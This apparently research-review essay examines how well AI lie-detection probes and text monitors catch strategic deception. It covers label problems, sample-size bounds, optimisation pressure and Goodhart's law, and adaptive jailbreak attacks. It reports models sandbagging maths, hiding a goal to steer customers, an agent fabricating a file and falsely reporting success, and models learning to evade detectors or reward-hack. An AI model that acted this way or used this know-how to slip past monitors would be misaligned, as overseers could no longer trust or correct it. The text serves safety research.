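In the first row, an AUROC of 0.75 alongside a balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests that much of the problem was a badly placed threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary answers. An earlier result also depended on how the threshold was set. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a deception probe caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

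A text monitor that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, but the researchers had selected the lies by reading that same reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular, because any lie that researchers can confirm is one that some method can detect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and got much better results on most of them. The exception was a model trained to do badly on maths questions in English, on which the probes had an AUROC of 0.63. Cooney and colleagues had found the hidden aim unusually well established in this kind of model, which reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. After further tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggested that the model may not believe it has the aim when it is merely asked about it. When they put an example of the behaviour in the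 conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

Researchers who respond to a detector's apparent miss by deciding that the label was wrong may well be right, but they are no longer measuring the detector's misses. To use the result as evidence about the detector, they would need a way to establish what the model believed that does not depend on the detector.

A hidden aim can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only if its instructions marked them as enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions marked the user as a free customer, it caught only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that case. Whatever the explanation,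 an auditor who questioned the model as a free customer would have learned almost nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

### Judging an agent by its actions

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about AI agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday computer tasks with some source of pressure, such as a limit on searches or a file that would not open. A language model compared each agent's report with a record of its actions. One agent had to forward an emailed return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Another agent admitted the failure and received a lower task-completion score.

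The record makes such labels much easier to check than labels about beliefs. A report counts as false if the record contradicts it, and as concealment only if the agent had already seen the problem it left out. But Zhang and colleagues say they judge the report, not the agent's intent, because an agent that wrongly reports success may have lost track of its own work.

Their probes could not have detected the agents' intent in any case. They replayed the agents' transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations. Such a probe may learn to recognise a report that doesn't fit the record, but it cannot detect anything that only the reporting agent computed.

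False reports are worth catching whatever causes them, and a company can measure how many its detector misses. This fits what Cooney and colleagues call the "weak hope", that lie detectors can help an audit alongside other tools even if they respond to something merely correlated with lying. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support claims such as 95% confidence that a model has no belief in a particular hidden goal, which they consider well out of reach for current methods. The weak hope leaves out the most worrying case, a model that behaves honestly until it has a good chance of succeeding, and so produces few false reports before then.

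### Whether simple cases carry over

A probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception. FAR.AI's deception team gives a reason to expect this in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). A model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex. But to keep up a false story across many situations, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it, and a probe could detect either. The team adds that researchers have not studied well enough whether such probes work in new situations.

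Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they do not predict that it will fail. They also point out that a pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, without any component that represents this kind of attack. The search finds each such attack separately, so a detector trained on some of them would have nothing to recognise in the rest.

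Probes do not transfer reliably even between simple cases. Yoo and Skapars found that their role-play probe did poorly on deliberate underperformance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, who deny facts that the models normally state. In the first version of the test, only the false answers came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could do well by recognising the instructions. In the second, true and false answers followed the same character instructions. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

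| Probe | Character instructions with false answers only | Same instructions with all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Trained on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Anthropic's two-answer probe | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| The study's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Many of the older probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. In one test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the older probes tended to rate the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some other tests. The new probe avoided this mistake because its training included instructions to answer incorrectly. Yet on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?"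 probe passed all three of the study's tests for false cues and still scored 0.171 when the character instructions were the same, presumably because an unidentified cue was misleading it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a good detector should flag role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts the flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says by default and could mislead users. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* lists as a weakness of earlier probes that they often flag fiction and role-play. A probe that flagged every falsehood spoken in character would do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

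Lie-detection contests avoid some of these choices by using many kinds of lie. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), teams built detectors for models induced to lie in different ways. Nineteen teams took part, according to EleutherAI, which competed. Al Zami and colleagues later scored their own methods on eight of the ten hidden test sets. An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.784, which would have placed it fifth of 30 entries. Their more elaborate detector averaged 0.657 and would have come sixteenth. The winning entry among those with access to activations used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. That method is sensible for models that will reveal their own deception, but it offers little reassurance about a model that would conceal it.

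### How many cases would be enough

Suppose researchers settled every dispute about labels, and a probe then caught all n genuine cases of strategic deception in a test. At 95% confidence, the earlier formula for an unbroken run of catches still allows a miss rate of up to about

3/n

A developer needs about 3,000 genuine cases without a miss to support the claim that a detector's miss rate is below 0.1%, which matches the 99.9% that Nanda calls highly reliable. If the detector misses one case, the developer needs about 4,700.

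The most carefully controlled test sets are far smaller. The table shows what a perfect score on each would establish, though no detector has achieved one.

| Test set | Cases | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's lies with the same opening sentence as honest replies | 34 | 8.4% |
| Llama's lies with the same wording as honest replies | 78 | 3.8% |
| All Llama's lies in that part of Liars' Bench | 139 | 2.1% |
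| Needed for a 0.1% bound | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Larger test sets exist, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Cooney and colleagues' set of instructed lies and honest answers has about 5,000 examples, but all the lies come from 64 prompts. If a probe tends to catch either all or none of the lies from a given prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 64, and a probe that caught every lie in the set could still miss up to 4.6% of lies in general. Their models trained to lie have only seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Even if those seven were a random sample, a probe that caught them all could miss about a third of other such behaviours.

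They were not a random sample, and neither are the other constructed examples. The 3/n bound applies only to the population the cases came from, so a developer relying on it needs cases drawn from the conditions of use. Researchers instead choose situations in which they can make a model lie and then confirm that it did. A model may treat such a situation as fiction or recognise it as a test. Requiring confirmation also excludes the lies that are hardest to detect. Suppose a probe catches all 3,000 confirmed cases, but 10% of real deception is of a kind nobody could have confirmed, and the probe misses half of that. Its overall miss rate is then at least 5%, which is 50 times the bound of 0.1%.

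False alarms are much easier to measure. If strategic deception is rare, almost all of a model's ordinary work is honest, so a developer can run the probe on a million everyday exchanges and see how often it raises an alarm. A low rate makes each alarm worth investigating, but it doesn't show how much deception the probe would catch, since a probe that never responded to anything would also have no false alarms.

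A company also cannot easily collect the missing cases from real use. Random audits of a model's work help only if the reviewers recognise deception when they read it. They would therefore find only cases that some other method can already detect, just as hospital records omit patients whose sepsis no doctor suspected. A developer that had caught a model strategically deceiving it 3,000 times would presumably retrain or withdraw that model, so it would end up using the probe on a different one.

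## What happens when something is optimised against the monitor?

When developers retrain a model because a probe has flagged it, the new model partly reflects what the probe can detect. This is one form of optimisation pressure, meaning any process that favours what a detector does not flag. The pressure can come from users searching for inputs that pass, training that rewards a model for not being flagged, or developers keeping whichever version raises the fewest alarms.

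Optimisation pressure pushes towards whatever the probe misses, so a miss rate of 5% on a fixed set of cases can be far lower than the miss rate after optimisation. An ordinary distribution shift, such as users sending longer prompts, may or may not make the probe less accurate, but it has no particular tendency to produce the cases the probe misses.

### Keeping the version with the fewest alarms

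This kind of pressure can arise even if nobody wants to defeat the monitor. Suppose a team trains three versions of a model and runs each on 1,000 test episodes, each episode being one attempt at a task. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the monitor raises no false alarms.

| Version | Bad episodes | Monitor's sensitivity | Alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 95% | 76 | 4 |
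| C | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

Version B misbehaves less often than A. Version C misbehaves as often as A, but in ways the monitor flags less often. The team knows only the number of alarms, so it picks C and believes it has cut misbehaviour by more than a third.

Luck can also mislead the team. If it tests 20 versions on 1,000 episodes each, and every version has a 9.5% chance of raising an alarm in an episode, the average will be about 95 alarms, but the luckiest version will typically have about 78. Running that version on another 1,000 episodes would probably produce around 95. Rerunning version C would not reveal its problem, because whatever lowered its count the first time would lower it again.

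In practice the selection may be spread over months. Engineers investigate some alarms, change the training data and retrain, then repeat this until the alarms stop. After enough rounds, they have done by hand roughly what a training algorithm would have done. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a more direct accident, in which training put pressure on models' written reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT). It warns that there are many ways for developers to accidentally train against properties they meant to leave alone, and that they can end up "radically misled" by their own evaluations.

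Still, using a detector to choose among finished models usually weakens it less than training models to pass it. Suppose a company has 100 different training recipes, 20 of which would produce a well-behaved model, and a test that passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the rest. If it tries every recipe without adjusting any, 18 good models and 8 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 69% chance of being good. If the company instead trained every model until it passed, and the bad ones learned only how to pass, that chance would fall to 20%, the same as without the test. The 69% figure depends on the recipes really being different. If they all share a flaw that the test can't detect, trying more of them doesn't help.

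### Training on the detector's verdicts

Training on a detector doesn't have to go that badly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 episodes are bad, and the detector catches 95 of them. The developers then train the model on the detector's outputs. Training corrects the behaviour in 80 of the 95 cases and changes it in the other 15 to a form that the detector does not flag. The five episodes that the detector originally missed stay the same.

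| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged | 95 | 0 |
| Missed | 5 | 20 |
| Share of episodes that are bad | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 0% |

Someone who cares how the model behaves has good reason to like this result, since misbehaviour has fallen by four-fifths. Training against a detector may also be the only practical way to make such a correction. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) gives the example of honesty, which people find very hard to judge from a model's answers alone. If a probe can detect it, refusing to train on the probe leaves the model less honest than it could be.

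However, the detector is now much less useful to someone deciding whether the model is safe to release. The alarms have stopped, but they would also have stopped if training had corrected every fault, so nobody can tell from the detector whether none, 2% or 10% of episodes are bad. There are also four times as many undetected bad episodes as before.

The better choice depends partly on how much an alarm achieves. If each alarm prevents the harm with probability r, then without training the model causes

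100 − 95r

harmful outcomes per 1,000 episodes. With training it causes 20, because there are no alarms to act on. The two are equal when r is about 84%. A system that blocks a reply before the user receives it may do better than that, and then it is safer to keep the detector out of training. If an alarm only summons staff to look at what a fast agent has already done, r could be much lower and training would prevent more harm.

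That comparison leaves out the value of the 95 flagged cases as evidence. Developers can look for a common cause and test whether a remedy works. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists this among the benefits of detecting misalignment. It also says that researchers might even train against a detector, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

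A developer could also train on one detector and keep a second out of training. If the second one catches 60% of the 20 remaining bad episodes, it flags 12 and misses 8. The model then behaves better and the developer still has some warning, as long as the two detectors don't have the same weaknesses. To find out how the 95 cases divided into 80 and 15, the developer would still need to audit a random sample of episodes that raised no alarm.

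### What decides whether the model improves

In experiments, models trained against a detector sometimes learn to evade it instead of behaving better. The more useful results are about when this training does produce the intended behaviour.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set up a case where lying paid unless a probe caught it. They gave a model some facts about a company and a question from, for instance, its finance chief. A lie was an answer that contradicted the facts. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. If the probe had sensitivity s and missed lies at random, lying would earn on average

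2 × (1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

When s is above one-third, this is less than the 1 for telling the truth, so even a poor probe should have made honesty the better policy.

When the model learned by trying out its own answers, training with a probe that detected 95% of lies left it lying 8% of the time. With probes that detected fewer than about 70%, it lied in the great majority of cases. This is probably because a real probe's misses follow a pattern. A model that keeps trying different answers can come across that pattern, and the probe's average detection rate then no longer reflects the model's chance of being caught.

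The model was also more likely to be honest when it was trained on fixed pairs of answers instead of trying out its own. It then lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of sensitivity. A stronger penalty for drifting from its original way of answering also helped, and at about 70% sensitivity brought lying close to zero. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use so strong a penalty, because modern training for reasoning uses ever weaker ones. Their main model, which has 8 billion parameters, had also already been trained for honesty.

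In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether it matters that a monitor's errors follow a pattern. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving them. They then simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct verdicts at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

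A monitor's validation score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Four text monitors had similar scores before training, but the more capable ones generally remained more effective during it. The model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

Wong and colleagues also compared penalising flagged answers with leaving them out of training. Leaving them out puts less pressure on the model, because it gets no signal pushing it away from whatever the probe reads. With this method, the probe's readings kept their meaning, although the model still learned to use the loophole in some runs. Heavier penalties suppressed the loophole more often but also increased the pressure on the model to adapt to the monitor.

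Having learned to use a lower threshold and easier training problems, the researchers did better on two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model tended to agree with patients' mistaken guesses, and both a probe and a text monitor reduced this to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the text monitor stopped the model from padding its answers with invented facts, but the probe helped only slightly. The probe had caught 68% of bad cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned.

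The most favourable evidence for training on probes comes from the company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one set of probes to find doubtful claims in the answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B, and had the model retract or correct them. Other probes scored the corrections, and training rewarded the high-scoring ones. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with, while 35 came from corrections in the text making the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and corrections already reduced hallucinations by about 31% without this training.

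The probes that supplied the reward were still usable after training, ranking corrections about as well on the trained model as on the original. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more cautious. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

One reason it worked may be that the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Training could raise the score by changing the text, but not by directly altering the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues think that in this case learning the task was easier for the model than deceiving the probe, and that more training might change this. A frozen copy would also be of limited use for detecting hidden intentions, because probes on it can't detect anything that only the trained model computes.

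### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In each, someone pursues a goal through a measure that stands in for it. For a monitor, the goal is less misbehaviour and the measure is the number of alarms.

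In the regressional variant, choosing the best score also means choosing the most luck. Their simplest model is

measure = goal + noise

If the two parts are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, half of an outstanding score is noise on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. Choosing the luckiest of the 20 identical models is another example, as is part of Google's search for a good probe. Picking whichever of 100 random starting points did best on validation data lowered the weighted error on test data by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but another of the 100 often did much better on the test data. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, because the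 chosen option is usually still better than a random one.

The extremal variant occurs when optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. Similarly, a drop from 95 alarms to 80 may well reflect better behaviour, but a model trained until it raises no alarms may behave unlike anything in the validation data. This would explain why Cundy and Gleave's penalty for drifting from the original model helped.

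In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the measure without changing the goal, or breaks the connection between them. For example, a teacher can alter pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, training can remove the signal a probe detects but leave the behaviour in place.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Users who search for prompts that pass a monitor are another example. The variants often occur together. For example, developers who repeatedly use a monitor to select models may at first choose models that passed by luck, and later choose models that passed because of weaknesses in the monitor.

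### A marker that improved while more patients died

The best-known medical example involves drugs given to heart attack survivors. Survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and doctors knew that patients with many of them were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

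The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats, so by that measure treatment could work for all of them. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives these results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
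| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The largest increase was in the kind of death they were meant to prevent. Investigators stopped using both drugs in the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not prescribe either drug to patients whose irregular beats after a heart attack cause few or no symptoms.

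Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. A doctor with 50 such patients would have expected about four deaths instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the comparison of deaths showed the harm, because milder problems (fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances) were about equally common in the two groups.

CAST shows that treating a marker can fail, but not that it usually does. Drugs that lower blood pressure, for example, do prevent strokes. The number of irregular heartbeats predicted deaths until doctors began to lower it, and nobody could have learned from the heartbeats alone what would happen then. A developer who trains a model to set off fewer of the monitor's alarms is in the same position, except that missed misbehaviour is much harder to count than deaths.

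### Attackers who can keep trying

Users can't change a model's weights, but they can change what they send it. Anthropic argues that probes have an advantage here because attackers can craft inputs that manipulate Claude's final output, but "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations." Kramár and colleagues at Google are less hopeful about their own probes. They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate" of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and cite other research arguing that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible.

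The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic compares two targets for an attacker, while Google's team reports how much its improvements helped. But the red-teamers who found just one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's tests were attacking the combined system, so their results don't show how well the probe works alone. Google's results compare detectors more directly, though with fixed sets of attacks.

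| Detector | Published jailbreaks missed | Attacks written for the study missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a text monitor | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe was better than the text monitor at detecting published jailbreaks but much worse at detecting the new attacks. The simplest probe was far worse than the text monitor at both. Reading activations therefore doesn't protect a detector by itself, and any advantage seems to depend on the probe's design and the attack.

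An attacker's persistence matters as much as the monitor's average miss rate. If attempts are independent and the monitor misses 1% of them, 69 attempts give an attacker an even chance of getting at least one through. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises that number to 693, which would deter some people but not a determined group with automated tools. Real attackers also learn from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than this calculation suggests.

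A company can limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts that raise repeated alarms. If it suspends a user after five alarms, and the monitor misses 1% of attacks, an attacker has only a 4.9% chance of getting one through before being suspended. If the monitor misses 42%, the chance is 93%, so the limit is of little use with a weak monitor. The limit can also lead to innocent users being suspended. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests would raise about five alarms, so the company would need to count alarms over a limited period or have somebody review them.

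In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's deception team makes a claim like Anthropic's about training, arguing that a model has more difficulty hiding from a probe than from a text monitor. The model uses its existing internal representations for other work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and it has trouble learning entirely new ones late in training. Ordinary training also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. The team reports surprisingly little adaptation to probes in its experiments. Wong and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because an ordinary penalty based on a probe was enough to change the activations the probe read. The studies used different tasks and models, and neither settles what would happen in the largest models.

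### Would it help to know what the monitor responds to?

Training a model against a detector is worthwhile only if it corrects enough of the flagged behaviour, rather than teaching the model to misbehave undetected. Knowing why the detector works could help predict which will happen more often. If the model can't misbehave without the signal a probe reads, training can stop the probe from flagging it only by stopping the misbehaviour. But if the signal is a by-product, as readable signals may well be, training could remove the signal and leave the misbehaviour unchanged.

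Knowing what a monitor relies on could also help a team notice when a model has been accidentally optimised against it. Suppose a team knows that its probe relies partly on blunt phrasing. If a new version of the model is more polite and triggers fewer alarms, the team has a specific reason to check whether the model's behaviour has also improved. This knowledge also makes it easier to choose a second detector that relies on something else.

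But an explanation describes the model that researchers examined. Further training may give the model a way to produce the same behaviour without a signal that was once essential. Researchers would have to repeat the work after any training that put pressure on the probe, which is when they would most want to rely on the old explanation.

An incomplete explanation can encourage a mistake, as it did with breast cancer surgery. The doctors who prescribed encainide had a plausible account of how it would save lives. The trial's investigators could tell that they should stop without knowing the reasons for the extra deaths, which remained unknown even after the trial.

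When a company chooses among many versions, the one it picks may have tested well by luck. Understanding how the monitor works doesn't correct for this, so the company needs fresh test cases. Understanding is also of limited help against attackers. A company that understands its probe's weaknesses can repair some of them, but an attacker can find others by trial and error without understanding the probe. Publishing an explanation of how the monitor works might save attackers much of that effort, so a company may have to choose between letting outsiders check the monitor and keeping its weaknesses private.
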